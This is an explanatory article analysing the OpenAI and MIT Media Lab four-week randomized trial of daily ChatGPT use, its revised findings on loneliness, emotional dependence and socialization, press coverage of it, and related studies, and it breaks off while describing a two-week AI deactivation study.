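# Cathy Mengying Fang's trial on heavy chatbot use and loneliness

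## How the trial worked and what random assignment showed

Some people turn to chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which converse by text or voice, for company and emotional support. Some studies found that talking to a chatbot relieves loneliness, at least for a while, but other researchers worry that users withdraw from people or come to depend on the program. A survey cannot easily settle the matter, because lonely people may seek out chatbots in the first place. In March 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported a four-week randomized trial of 981 adults asked to talk to ChatGPT every day. Participants who chose to talk longer ended the month lonelier on average, more dependent on the chatbot and less in touch with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and the kind of conversation, but not how long participants talked. The trial paper's conclusions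 about the effects of the assigned conditions have since changed.

Cathy Mengying Fang, the paper's first author, is a researcher at the MIT Media Lab who studies how people relate to AI systems. She also worked on *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), by Shi, Fang and colleagues, a later analysis of the same participants on whom people prefer to confide in. Four of the trial paper's eleven authors, Jason Phang, Michael Lampe, Lama Ahmad and Sandhini Agarwal, worked at OpenAI. The company supplied the ChatGPT accounts and obtained ethics approval jointly with MIT, so it was helping to study its own product. The trial was part of a larger project that included *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), in which Phang and colleagues examined the trial's 31,857 conversations alongside ordinary ChatGPT use.

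Fang, Liu and colleagues first described the trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (March 2025). They revised the analysis and main results in the current version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (October 2025).

### Nine conditions

The researchers asked every participant to talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o model through ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and set no upper limit. They varied two things between participants.

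One factor the trial assigned at random was the chatbot's mode, which was text, neutral voice or engaging voice. The text mode was ordinary ChatGPT and served as the control. In the neutral voice mode, the chatbot was instructed to behave more professionally. In the engaging voice mode, it was instructed to be more responsive and expressive, both in what it said and in its intonation. A comparison between engaging voice and text therefore mixes the effect of hearing speech with the effect of those instructions. Voice participants were also randomly assigned a voice that resembled either a man's or a woman's.

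The other was the conversation type. In the open-ended type, again the control, participants could talk about whatever they liked. In the other two, they received a new prompt by email each day. One personal prompt was "Help me reflect on what I am most grateful for in my life", and one non-personal prompt was "Let's discuss how historical events shaped modern technology." These two types were meant to imitate the two main uses of chatbots, as companion and as assistant.

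The trial crossed three modes with three conversation types, making nine conditions. This design uses participants efficiently, since each comparison between modes can draw on participants from all three conversation types, and vice versa.

The prompts influenced what participants discussed, but less than the condition names suggest. Shi and colleagues used language models to summarize and classify the conversations. They classified 43.1% of those in the personal condition as emotional support and empathy, compared with 9.6% in the open-ended condition and close to zero in the non-personal condition. More than half of the "personal" conversations were therefore about something other than emotional support, so the trial tested less intimate chatbot use than a user of a companion app might experience.

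Participants filled in a survey before they began, three weekly surveys and a last one in the fourth week. The researchers preregistered the study, meaning they filed a plan for it in advance.

### The four scales

Two of the trial's outcomes were loneliness, the feeling of being isolated, and socialization, contact with family and friends. The trial measured loneliness with the eight-item UCLA Loneliness Scale, on which respondents rate how often they, for example, lack companionship or feel left out. Scores run from 1 to 4. It measured socialization with the six-item Lubben Social Network Scale, on which respondents report how many relatives and friends they hear from, can confide in or could call on for help. Scores run from 0 to 5. It makes sense to measure both, since a person with many friends and relatives can still feel alone.

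The remaining two concern the chatbot itself. Emotional dependence, scored from 1 to 5, covers feeling a need for the chatbot and distress at being without it. Problematic use is excessive or compulsive use that harms other parts of life, and the trial measured it with the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale. The March version gives the scale's maximum as 5 in one place and 4 in another, which makes the size of any effect a little harder to judge.

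Fang and colleagues report in the March version that the average participant was moderately lonely (2.22) and moderately sociable (3.23) at the start. Dependence and problematic use were both low, at 1.45 and 1.20, where 1 is the lowest possible score. These two scores come from a survey taken after a week of chatbot use, because it is hard to ask people how much they need a chatbot they haven't tried. The analyses adjust final scores for starting scores, so if one mode made people more dependent within the first few days, the starting score would already include that effect and the adjustment would remove it.

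### Who stayed in

The researchers enrolled 2,539 people through CloudResearch, an online service that recruits study participants. Of these, 1,911 completed the first survey, and the final analysis included 981, or 39% of those enrolled.

Shi and colleagues explain why 1,558 people are missing from the final sample. The largest group, 644 people, missed too many daily tasks, for instance by completing fewer than three in a week. Another 535 lacked the first or the last survey, and 102 missed weekly surveys. The researchers dropped 101 people for low use (fewer than ten messages a session, or fewer than twelve sessions) and 12 with no recorded use. They also removed 29 who were assigned a voice condition but typed instead, and 13 who had incomplete records or gave a gender other than male or female, which the statistical models could not accommodate. The last 122 either withdrew or were duplicate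 entries. These counts add up to 1,558. Shi and colleagues also write that 1,394 people completed the four weeks, but that number equals the sum of the first five exclusion counts and may be a mistake.

Losing so many people weakens the comparison, because random assignment makes the groups alike at enrolment, but the people who stay may differ between conditions. Some exclusion rules also depend on behaviour that the condition could influence. Only voice participants could break the rule against typing, and fewer people would be excluded for low use if they enjoyed their assigned mode.

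Those who remained were 39.9 years old on average, and about half were women. Nearly half (47.2%) already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week, but 69.6% had never used its voice mode and about 71% had never used a companion chatbot such as Replika. The trial is therefore mostly about ordinary adults using a general-purpose assistant, and it offers less evidence about people with a long attachment to an AI companion.

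### Minutes of use

Random assignment clearly changed how long people talked. In the March version, Fang and colleagues estimate that daily use averaged 4.35 minutes for text, 5.56 for neutral voice and 6.16 for engaging voice. They measured time instead of messages because people tend to put several questions into one typed message but ask them one at a time aloud. Daily use also varied by conversation type, averaging 6.02 minutes for open-ended conversations, 5.12 for personal ones and 4.92 for non-personal ones.

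These are modest amounts. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the required minimum, and text users averaged less than that minimum. Individual use ranged from about one minute a day to nearly 28. Users of the engaging voice talked about 40% longer than text users, a difference that matters a good deal for interpreting the rest of the March version.

### The March results

In March, voice looked better than text in regressions, which estimate how an outcome differs with one factor while holding other listed factors equal. Each factor's estimate is called its coefficient (β). Compared with text users, neutral voice users ended less lonely (β = -0.04) and less dependent on the chatbot (β = -0.07), as did engaging voice users (β = -0.03 and -0.11). Both voice groups also had slightly lower problematic use.

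Even taken at face value, these differences were small. Participants' starting loneliness scores had a standard deviation (their typical spread) of 0.77 points, so a difference of 0.04 points is about a twentieth of that.

The advantage also faded among heavy users. When the researchers let the effect of mode vary with daily use, long conversations with the neutral voice were associated with less socialization (β = -0.05) and more problematic use (β = 0.03) than long conversations by text. In the March results, participants given personal prompts ended slightly lonelier than those given open-ended conversations (β = 0.03), but less dependent (β = -0.06) and with less problematic use (β = -0.03). These differences also lost significance once the model included an interaction with daily use.

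### Why October's answer differs

In the much plainer October abstract, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the experimental conditions, even though the chatbot and its users behaved differently across conditions. The body of that version contains a partial exception. Personal conversations were associated with slightly lower dependence (β = -0.09, p = 0.05) and lower problematic use than open-ended ones. The p value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the condition had no effect, and 0.05 is the customary threshold for significance.

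The March model adjusted for daily use, but October's primary model did not. This is an important change, and the October approach is sounder for a randomized comparison.

Suppose a text user and an engaging voice user both talk for six minutes a day. That is ordinary for the engaging voice but well above average for text, so the text user is probably keener on the chatbot than most people, or has more empty time to fill. If such people tend to be lonelier anyway, text will look worse than voice even though the text chatbot didn't cause the difference. Random assignment made the groups comparable, and matching them on minutes undoes that. The adjustment also hides any effect that voice has *through* longer use. If an engaging voice keeps people talking longer, and talking longer harms them, that harm is part of the voice's total effect, but the March model excludes it.

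Adjusting for minutes of use would tend to make voice look better than it was, which fits the March results. Voice users talked longer, and in the March data longer use went with worse scores on all four outcomes. The adjustment would tend to have the opposite effect on personal conversations. These were shorter than open-ended ones, so the March model would tend to understate how low dependence was in the personal group. Consistent with this, the coefficient went from -0.06 in March to -0.09 in October.

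The precision of the estimates changed too. A standard error measures how far an estimate would typically vary from one sample to another. For personal conversation and dependence, it more than doubled, from about 0.02 in March to 0.044 in October, although both versions analyse 981 people.

The March regression table lists 981 observations but 4,896 residual degrees of freedom, which is the number of rows of data minus the number of coefficients. The model has nine coefficients: a constant, two for mode, two for conversation type, and one each for starting score, daily use, age and gender. That implies 4,905 rows, exactly five for each participant, and there were five surveys. The March text contains no explanation of the mismatch. If each person did appear five times and the regression treated the rows as independent people, the standard errors would be too small by a factor of about the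 square root of five, or 2.24, which is close to the actual ratio of 2.2 between the standard errors in the two versions.

This would make a large difference to the March findings. The last column below shows rough p values recalculated with standard errors 2.24 times as large.

| Comparison | Outcome | March β | March p | Recalculated p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice vs text | Loneliness | -0.04 | 0.005 | 0.21 |
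| Neutral voice vs text | Dependence | -0.07 | 0.0002 | 0.10 |
| Neutral voice vs text | Problematic use | -0.03 | 0.001 | 0.14 |
| Engaging voice vs text | Loneliness | -0.03 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Engaging voice vs text | Dependence | -0.11 | < 0.0001 | about 0.01 |
| Engaging voice vs text | Problematic use | -0.04 | 0.0001 | 0.08 |
| Personal vs open-ended | Loneliness | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Personal vs open-ended | Dependence | -0.06 | 0.004 | 0.20 |
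| Personal vs open-ended | Problematic use | -0.03 | 0.0007 | 0.13 |

Only the lower dependence among engaging voice users would clearly survive, and that comparison is still adjusted for minutes of use, which had risen most in that mode. The March version already gave reason for caution, because it also includes a mixed model, a kind of regression designed for repeated answers from the same person, that showed no significant effect of condition.

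October's exception for personal conversations should probably carry little weight. For each of four outcomes, there are two voice modes to compare with text and two conversation types to compare with open-ended talk. That makes sixteen comparisons, and about one would pass the threshold by chance alone. "No significant effects" also does not mean that the conditions were equivalent. With a standard error of 0.044, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference in dependence of about 0.12 points on the five-point scale, but it could easily have missed a smaller one.

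### A shift in whom people would confide in

Conversation type may have had a clearer effect on an outcome that the four scales did not measure. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose a chatbot, a human or both to talk about personal issues. Shi and colleagues found that the share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% in the personal condition and from 24.9% to 34.4% in the open-ended condition, but changed little in the non-personal condition (20.2% to 19.0%). The share choosing a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3% in the personal condition. It fell by about five points in the open-ended condition, which did not differ significantly from the change in the non-personal condition.

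However, the personal group was already eleven points more inclined towards AI than the non-personal group before the conversations could have had any effect. If the groups were about equal in size, that gap is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Uneven dropout could have produced it, or participants may have known their condition when they answered. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preference and still found a significant difference between the conditions, but adjusting for one answer does not guarantee that the groups were alike in other respects. The outcome is also a stated preference, and nobody tracked whom participants actually turned to.

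### No group without a chatbot

All nine conditions involved daily conversations with ChatGPT, so the trial can compare different ways of using a chatbot but cannot compare using one with going without. In the March version, loneliness and socialization both fell slightly over the four weeks across conditions (β = -0.02 for each). Fang and colleagues caution that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Without a group that spent the same four weeks away from the chatbot, the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT comforted people or drew them away from their friends.

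## Heavier daily use and the four outcomes

The assigned conditions made little difference, but participants who chose to spend more time using the chatbot had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Fang's team report this finding in both the March version of the paper and the abstract of the October revision. The March version includes detailed estimates of how much worse the outcomes were.

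### The size of the differences

In March, Fang and colleagues predicted each participant's final score from daily use, age, gender, condition and the starting score on the same scale. They converted daily minutes into standard deviations above or below the average, so each coefficient for daily use is the difference in final scores associated with one standard deviation more use.

The four outcomes have different scales, so the raw coefficients are hard to compare. Dividing each coefficient by the standard deviation of participants' starting scores on that outcome puts them all in the same unit.

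| Outcome | March β for daily use | Spread of starting scores | β divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | 0.034 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| Socialization (0 to 5) | -0.054 | 0.92 | -0.06 |
| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | 0.106 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Problematic use | 0.040 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Suppose two women of the same age, in the same condition, both start with the average loneliness score of 2.22. One talks to ChatGPT for the average 5.32 minutes a day and the other for one standard deviation longer. The model predicts that the second woman will end the month 0.034 points lonelier than the first. The loneliness score is the average of eight answers, each on a four-step scale, so this difference is about a quarter of one step on one question. That is equivalent to one in four of the heavier users answering "sometimes" instead of "rarely" to a single question, with all other answers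 unchanged.

All four links are small, but those with dependence and problematic use are two to four times as large as those with loneliness and socialization. Most participants scored close to the lowest possible value for problematic use, so the spread of scores was narrow, and a difference of 0.04 points looks larger when divided by that spread.

The link between use and dependence is also less surprising than the link between use and loneliness. Somebody who feels a need for the chatbot will presumably open it more often, and the problematic use scale includes direct questions about excessive use. Some of the association may arise because minutes of use and these two scales measure overlapping things.

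The March standard errors were probably too small, but enlarging them weakens the daily-use results less than the voice results. The daily-use estimates were more precise to begin with because they draw on every participant, whereas a comparison of two modes leaves out the third. Working back from the p values for the modes and enlarging the standard errors by the same factor of 2.24 would give the link between daily use and loneliness a p value of roughly 0.01. The p value for the link with dependence would remain far below the usual threshold. Chance is therefore not a very good explanation of the pattern, even if the March p values make the evidence look stronger than it is.

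### What counted as heavy use

"Heavy" is relative here, since few participants came near the maximum of 27.65 minutes a day. If one standard deviation were, say, three minutes, the second woman in the example would be talking to ChatGPT for a little over eight minutes a day, which few people would call heavy use.

On the same assumption, the heaviest user was more than seven standard deviations above the average, and the model would predict a loneliness score about 0.25 points higher for that person than for an average user. That prediction deserves little trust because it extends a straight line, fitted mostly to people who talked for a few minutes, to a range with hardly any data. The harm per minute could grow or level off at high levels of use, but the trial included too few heavy users to show which. It provides even less evidence about people who spend hours a day with a chatbot.

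Minutes are also an imperfect measure of how much people wanted to talk. Some participants near the average may have done only the required five minutes. Others may have logged more minutes for the same conversation because they read or typed slowly.

### Why average loneliness could fall

In the March version, heavier users ended the month lonelier, yet loneliness across the whole sample fell by about 0.02 points.

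The two results are consistent because the daily-use coefficient compares participants with each other, while the average change compares the group with its own past. If everyone starts at a loneliness score of 2.22 and the average falls to 2.20, a person one standard deviation above average use would end at about 2.23, and a person one standard deviation below at about 2.17. The heavier user's loneliness has hardly changed, but they end up lonelier than the lighter user, whose loneliness has fallen.

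The trial cannot establish that ChatGPT caused the average fall, because it had no group without the chatbot. Holiday family gatherings can make people feel less alone for a few weeks whether or not they talk to a chatbot. People also tend to report fewer bad feelings when they answer the same questionnaire again.

The season explains the gap between heavier and lighter users less well, since both groups lived through the same weeks. It could contribute only if it affected the two groups differently. For instance, people with nobody to visit over a holiday might have felt lonelier and also had more time to talk to ChatGPT.

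### Which way the influence runs

The main difficulty with the finding is that the cause is unclear. Longer use may have made people lonelier, perhaps by taking time or attention away from friends. But loneliness may also have led people to use the chatbot more, or something else may have caused both.

Some of the trial's participants may have used the chatbot for more than five minutes to cope with loneliness. In MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?*, a republished article on AI companions, 12% of 404 regular users of companion apps said they were drawn to the apps for that reason. Unlike most of the trial's participants, these people had chosen a product meant for company.

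Adjusting for starting scores deals with part of this problem. If lonely people had used the chatbot more but stayed as lonely as before, comparing people with the same starting score would have removed the association, provided the score measured loneliness accurately. The finding is therefore more informative than a single survey in which heavy users are lonelier.

But the adjustment for starting loneliness does not account for other causes of loneliness that arise during the month. A man whose relationship ends in the second week might have an ordinary starting score, then spend his evenings talking to ChatGPT and end the month lonelier. In the regression, his data would look the same as those of someone the chatbot had made lonelier.

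Errors in the starting scores can also distort the association. Eight questions answered on one day give only a rough measure of how lonely a person usually is. Of two people who both score 2.2, one may normally be lonelier and have answered on a good day. Her later scores will drift back up towards her usual level, and if she also tends to use chatbots more, the model will associate the rise with her use. Adjusting for starting scores therefore removes only some of the difference between people, and the rest could substantially affect an association as small as 0.034 points.

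Other differences between participants could cause both heavier use and greater loneliness. Someone who has recently moved, lost a job or started working from home may have more time for a chatbot and fewer people to see. The main regression controlled for age and gender but not for these circumstances.

In another March analysis, Fang and colleagues added participants' traits, their perceptions of the chatbot and their starting scores on all four outcomes to the model. With these included, the loneliness coefficient for daily use shrank from 0.034 to 0.01, with a standard error of 0.01, which is compatible with no link between daily use and loneliness.

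The smaller coefficient looks like good evidence that some third factor was at work, but perceptions of the chatbot may themselves result from using it. If long conversations lead a person to see ChatGPT as a friend and so neglect human friends, then adjusting for perceptions would remove a real effect of use. The result is evidence against any sizeable effect of use that doesn't operate through the added factors. It doesn't show whether the association is due to those factors rather than to use, or whether use does harm through them.

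Dependence and heavier use could easily reinforce each other, with people using the chatbot more because they rely on it and relying on it more because they use it. Since the starting scores for dependence came from a week into the trial, the comparison begins partway through any such cycle.

### Testing the causal reading with the assigned modes

The researchers randomly assigned participants to a type of chatbot but did not assign an amount of daily use. Participants given the engaging voice chatbot used it for 1.81 minutes a day longer than those given the text chatbot, a difference caused by the random assignment rather than by participants' loneliness. If longer use is harmful, we might expect the engaging voice group to have done worse.

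In October, Fang's team found no significant effects of mode. Open-ended conversations also lasted 1.1 minutes a day longer than non-personal ones, but their outcomes were not significantly worse in the October results.

This is only weak evidence against the causal reading, because the expected harm was small. If one standard deviation is again three minutes, 1.81 extra minutes is 0.6 of a standard deviation. Multiplying by 0.034 gives an expected rise in loneliness of about 0.02 points. With corrected standard errors, the smallest difference between two modes that the trial could reliably detect was about 0.09 points. It would have needed nearly twenty times as many participants to detect a difference of 0.02.

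Dependence is a somewhat better test. The expected rise is about 0.06 points, and the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.12, so it would still usually miss an effect of the expected size.

The modes also differed in ways other than time spent. If a warm voice comforted people while the extra minutes made them lonelier, the two effects could cancel out. A minute of speech also may not be equivalent to a minute of typing, so assigning people to different modes is not the same as assigning them different amounts of use. A more direct test would vary the amount of use, for example by asking some people to give up AI assistants for a while.

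Comparing the randomized groups rules out some stronger claims. If each extra minute of daily use raised loneliness by a tenth of a point, the engaging voice group should have ended nearly 0.2 points lonelier than the text group. The trial would very probably have detected that difference, unless some benefit of the voice offset it.

### Press coverage and the researchers' own account

Fang and colleagues describe the link between daily use and the four outcomes as a correlation in the March abstract, and write in the paper that the analysis "cannot establish causation". Some news reports kept more of this caution than others.

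The Japan Times (2025) reported that higher use "may correspond with" increased loneliness, which is a fair description. Fortune (2025) wrote that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier". Although "might" softens the claim, the sentence still presents the chatbot as the cause, and "most loyal users" suggests people far more devoted than someone who talks to it for eight minutes a day. The same article quoted the abstract's more careful wording.

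Tech.co's headline, *Study Finds ChatGPT Is Addictive*, went much further than the evidence. Participants who talked to the chatbot longer tended to score higher on dependence and problematic use, but average scores on both were low, and the questionnaires did not diagnose addiction.

The education company DeepLearning.AI covered the same trial in *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, whose subheading was that ChatGPT "may ease loneliness but increase dependence". This is almost the opposite of Fortune's message about loneliness. DeepLearning.AI's claim fits the small average fall in loneliness over the month, while Fortune's fits the comparison between heavier and lighter users. Neither result shows that ChatGPT changed anyone's loneliness, and the DeepLearning.AI article noted that the trial had no control group without ChatGPT.

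In *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, a news story republished by MIT Media Lab, Fang warned against concluding that more use will necessarily cause harm. Sandhini Agarwal, a co-author at OpenAI, said in a version syndicated in Deccan Herald that the researchers wanted to help people "understand what their usage can mean" and to inform responsible design. Those aims are reasonable, but the trial does not settle whether heavier use causes harm, which users would need to know to judge whether cutting down would help.

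The March abstract remained in circulation long after October. A commentary on the technology site Silicon Canals, online by June 2026, quoted its sentence on daily use, and a Stanford University research repository still listed the trial by Fang and colleagues under its March title and abstract that month. This does little to mislead readers about heavier use, because the October version has the same overall finding. But the rest of the March abstract also describes apparent benefits of voice, which the researchers no longer report.

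## Attachment, trust and how participants saw the chatbot

People who use ChatGPT for the same eight minutes a day can end the month in quite different states. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research on video games, which found that heavily involved players could be better off than lonely people who played casually. They therefore also looked at participants' personal characteristics and how they saw the chatbot. This part of the March version is exploratory, meaning that the researchers looked for patterns without testing a prediction fixed in advance.

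The predictors include traits, such as attachment tendency, which participants reported before the trial, and perceptions of the chatbot, such as trust, which they reported at the end. The table lists the main March results. The last column again shows each coefficient divided by the spread of starting scores on that outcome.

| Predictor | Measured | Outcome | March β | β divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
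| Attachment tendency | Before | Loneliness | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Emotional avoidance | Before | Loneliness | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Earlier use of companion chatbots | Before | Dependence | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Trust in the chatbot | At the end | Dependence | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Trust in the chatbot | At the end | Problematic use | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Social attraction | At the end | Dependence | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Social attraction | At the end | Problematic use | 0.02 | 0.06 |
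| Social attraction | At the end | Socialization | -0.04 | -0.04 |
| Perceived empathic concern | At the end | Socialization | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Empathy felt for the chatbot | At the end | Loneliness | -0.06 | -0.08 |

The predictors come from different questionnaires, so the table gives only a rough idea of which links are strongest. None of them matters nearly as much as how lonely or social a participant was at the start. Someone who started the trial one point lonelier than another participant ended it 0.88 points lonelier on average, and the equivalent figure for socialization was 0.87. Traits and perceptions can explain only part of the remaining differences between participants.

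### Traits measured before the trial

Attachment tendency, which Fang's team interprets as readiness to attach to others, had the strongest link with later loneliness of any trait in the table. People high in emotional avoidance, who tend to avoid their own feelings, also ended the trial lonelier than others who started with the same loneliness score.

Participants reported these traits beforehand, so the trial's conversations cannot have produced them, but this doesn't show whether chatbot use made these people lonelier. People who attach strongly to others may become lonelier over many four-week periods, with or without a chatbot. A coefficient for attachment tendency alone therefore cannot show that they are especially vulnerable to chatbots. Researchers would have to compare them with similar people who didn't use one, or at least show that extra minutes of use go with more loneliness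 in them than in others.

Fang and colleagues report in their March abstract that participants with stronger attachment tendencies tended to be lonelier, and that those with higher trust in the chatbot tended to be more emotionally dependent on it. The abstract is easy to misread because it lists both traits and then both outcomes, matching them only with the word "respectively". Attachment tendency had no significant link with dependence or problematic use. One would expect such a link if the participants readiest to attach had been forming a bond with ChatGPT.

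Earlier use of companion chatbots was the trait associated with greater dependence on ChatGPT. About 280 of the 981 participants had used one, so this estimate rests on a fairly small group. Past use may have made them more likely to depend on ChatGPT, but they presumably already liked the idea of an artificial companion more than most people and might have become dependent anyway.

In the March results, participants whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite gender to their own ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. This finding has a stronger claim to be causal than others in this part of the paper, because the researchers assigned the voices at random. But it was one of a great many comparisons and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

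### What the attachment score measures

The trial measured attachment tendency with the Adult Attachment Scale, a questionnaire about how people relate to those close to them. Its three parts cover how comfortable a person is with intimacy (Close), how far they feel able to rely on others (Depend), and their fear of being abandoned or unloved (Anxiety). Fang and colleagues cut the scale from 18 questions to nine and combined the answers into one total.

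A single total combines comfort with closeness and fear of abandonment, which are very different things, so it can hide important differences between people. Suppose the total is an average of three equally weighted parts, each scored from 1 to 5. A woman who is at ease with intimacy (5), relies on others readily (4) and hardly worries about being left (1) averages 3.33. So does a man who is lukewarm about intimacy (3), reluctant to rely on anyone (2) and terrified of being left (5), although psychologists would call her securely attached and him anxious.

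Reverse-scoring the anxiety questions would separate these two people, but a high total would then mean security. The March result would imply that secure people ended up lonelier, which would be odd and doesn't match the paper's interpretation of the score.

Fear of abandonment is the likelier source of the link with loneliness, and it is the part of attachment that other research connects with chatbots. In a survey of 504 Chinese adults who had used conversational AI, described in PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use*, those with more attachment anxiety reported more problematic use. Participants answered only once, so the survey cannot show that anxiety came first, but it does suggest why the trial found no link between attachment and problematic use. If anxious people are more prone to problematic use and secure people less so, adding their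 scores together could cancel out the difference.

The link with loneliness could also come from overlap between the questionnaires. Doubting that others will be there when needed is close to feeling that there is nobody to turn to, which is much the same feeling that the loneliness scale measures. Because the starting loneliness score is imprecise, a second questionnaire that touches on this feeling would pick up some of what the first one missed. It would therefore help predict final loneliness even if attachment had no influence of its own.

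### Perceptions measured at the end

Trust had the largest coefficient in the table. Participants who trusted the chatbot more at the end of the month were also more dependent on it and reported more problematic use. Those who saw the chatbot more as a possible friend, a measure called social attraction, scored slightly higher on both and socialized less.

Participants reported their trust in the chatbot and their final dependence on it at about the same time, after four weeks of conversations, so the link between the two does not show that trust leads to dependence. Dependence could give people a reason to believe the chatbot is trustworthy, or a month of helpful answers could raise both. Some people also give higher ratings than others on any questionnaire, which would make the two scores rise together even if trust and dependence were unrelated. Adjusting for dependence after the first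 week does not rule out these explanations, because trust could have changed along with dependence over the following three weeks.

Perceptions appear to shift with use. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), researchers followed 149 people for five weeks, encouraging 89 of them to use a commercial chatbot for social and emotional conversations while the other 60 carried on as usual. In the encouraged group, perceived attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points and perceived AI empathy by about 26. Some of these increases may reflect what participants thought the researchers hoped to hear. Still, it is unsafe to assume that a perception recorded after a month of chatting was there at the start.

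Some favourable views of the chatbot went with better outcomes. Participants who thought it showed concern for them socialized more, and those who felt empathy for it were less lonely. The empathy result is a little surprising, because Fang and colleagues cite earlier work on the companion app Replika in which dependent users often felt obliged to look after the chatbot's supposed needs, sometimes harming their own mental health. Perhaps empathy for a chatbot is harmless unless users feel obliged to care for it. Or perhaps warm people, who tend to have close friendships, also feel more empathy for chatbots.

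The opposite signs for social attraction and perceived concern also need careful reading. The regression holds the other predictors constant, so the result for social attraction compares people who find the chatbot equally caring but differ in how much they see it as a friend. There may be few such people, because the two views tend to go together. When predictors overlap this much, modest changes to the model can alter a small coefficient or even reverse its sign.

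Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found that people who saw their chatbot as more human-like reported that it had more influence on their relationships.

### Chance findings and the October revision

The March analysis relates 47 predictors to four outcomes, which makes 188 coefficients. If no predictor had any real link with any outcome, about nine would pass the usual significance threshold by chance. This is a good reason to doubt the small results in the table, such as the 0.02 for social attraction and problematic use, though it doesn't make the table's results flukes. Fang and colleagues describe the perception results as "generating hypotheses".

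The October abstract still links higher trust and social attraction with higher dependence and problematic use, but it does not mention attachment. An abstract has room for only a few findings, so the omission doesn't prove that the link between attachment and loneliness disappeared in the new analysis. It does mean that the March figure of 0.11 should not be quoted as the paper's current result, nor should the March findings on emotional avoidance, earlier companion use and the two kinds of empathy.

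The links with trust and social attraction are therefore the best supported of the group. They appear in both versions under different statistics, but both versions analyse the same 981 people, so this doesn't show whether they would appear in a new sample. The October abstract also calls trust and social attraction "characteristics" of individuals, which makes them sound like fixed traits, when they could equally be a product of the month's conversations.

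### Four interaction patterns

In the March version, Fang and colleagues group the associations they found into four "interaction patterns". The socially vulnerable pattern combines high loneliness with low socialization and is associated with a strong attachment tendency. The technology-dependent pattern combines high dependence with high problematic use and is associated with trust in the chatbot and earlier use of companion chatbots. In the dispassionate pattern, people are less lonely and socialize more. In the casual pattern, dependence and problematic use are low.

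The researchers used each of these names to group predictors that were separately linked to an outcome. They did not sort participants into types. Trust and earlier use of companion chatbots were each linked to dependence, but that doesn't mean many participants had both. Very few people may have matched a whole pattern.

The patterns also overlap. A man who feels lonely, rarely sees his friends and never thinks about ChatGPT after closing it would be both socially vulnerable and casual. So it makes no sense to ask what share of the participants, let alone of ChatGPT's users, were socially vulnerable.

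Fang and colleagues use these patterns to argue for safeguards that adapt to the user. They suggest, for example, that a chatbot should keep more emotional distance as a person's use rises, so that it doesn't encourage someone who already relies on it heavily.

The trial gives this advice little support. It never tested a chatbot that became more distant as use increased. The closest comparison is between its two voices, and in the March results the neutral, more distant voice looked worse among heavy users. Those estimates are shaky, so they don't show that distance does harm.

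There is also a practical problem, because a company can measure how much someone uses a chatbot but can't see why their use has increased. Someone whose use doubles after a bereavement would find the chatbot becoming less warm just when they wanted comfort, and a person who fears abandonment might take that particularly badly. A safer first step might be to keep the chatbot's tone the same and have it encourage heavy users to contact people they know, though that would need testing too.

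### Regular users of companion chatbots

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, three of the trial's authors, also surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots for *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, the source of the earlier figure on coping with loneliness. Their statistical model accounted for about half of the variation in loneliness between respondents. The amount of chatbot use did not directly predict loneliness, but neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood), the size of a person's social network and problematic use did.

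Problematic use was a mediator in the model, linking the amount of use to loneliness. People who used companions more tended to report more problematic use, and people with more problematic use tended to be lonelier. Social attraction was a moderator, so the strength of an association depended on how far people saw the chatbot as a potential friend. An hour a day could therefore be harmless for one user and part of a problem for another, which fits the trial's suggestion that time spent is only one factor.

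A survey taken at one time can't establish that sequence, because the same associations would appear if loneliness led to compulsive use and compulsive use led to longer hours. The survey does have one advantage over the trial's four patterns. Liu and colleagues grouped respondents by their answers and found seven profiles, so each profile describes people who actually shared a combination of features. Some of these groups seemed to gain social confidence from their chatbots, while others risked becoming more isolated.

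Researchers disagree about whether such bonds count as attachment. In psychology, an attachment figure is someone a person wants nearby when distressed and whose support gives them the confidence to face the world, as a parent's does for a small child. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) applies the term to chatbots by defining it as a one-way emotional bond, which begins with expectations of usefulness and develops as the user comes to judge the AI emotionally. Sceptics doubt that these bonds meet the usual standard for attachment, or that heavy use meets the standard for addiction.

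The sceptics have the better case about this trial. Its dependence scale covers distress at being without the chatbot, which is close to what attachment researchers look for. But the average score was close to the lowest possible, so most participants probably felt little need for ChatGPT. Someone who has confided in the same companion chatbot for years might answer very differently.

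## What other studies show about cause and direction

Everyone in Fang's trial had a chatbot and chose how long to use it. Several teams have since changed people's use of AI, either by taking AI assistants away from regular users or by giving people a chatbot to talk to. Other teams only followed or surveyed people. Their results are weaker evidence about cause, but they cover longer periods and more intense use.

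### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, nearly three times the average in Fang's trial. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

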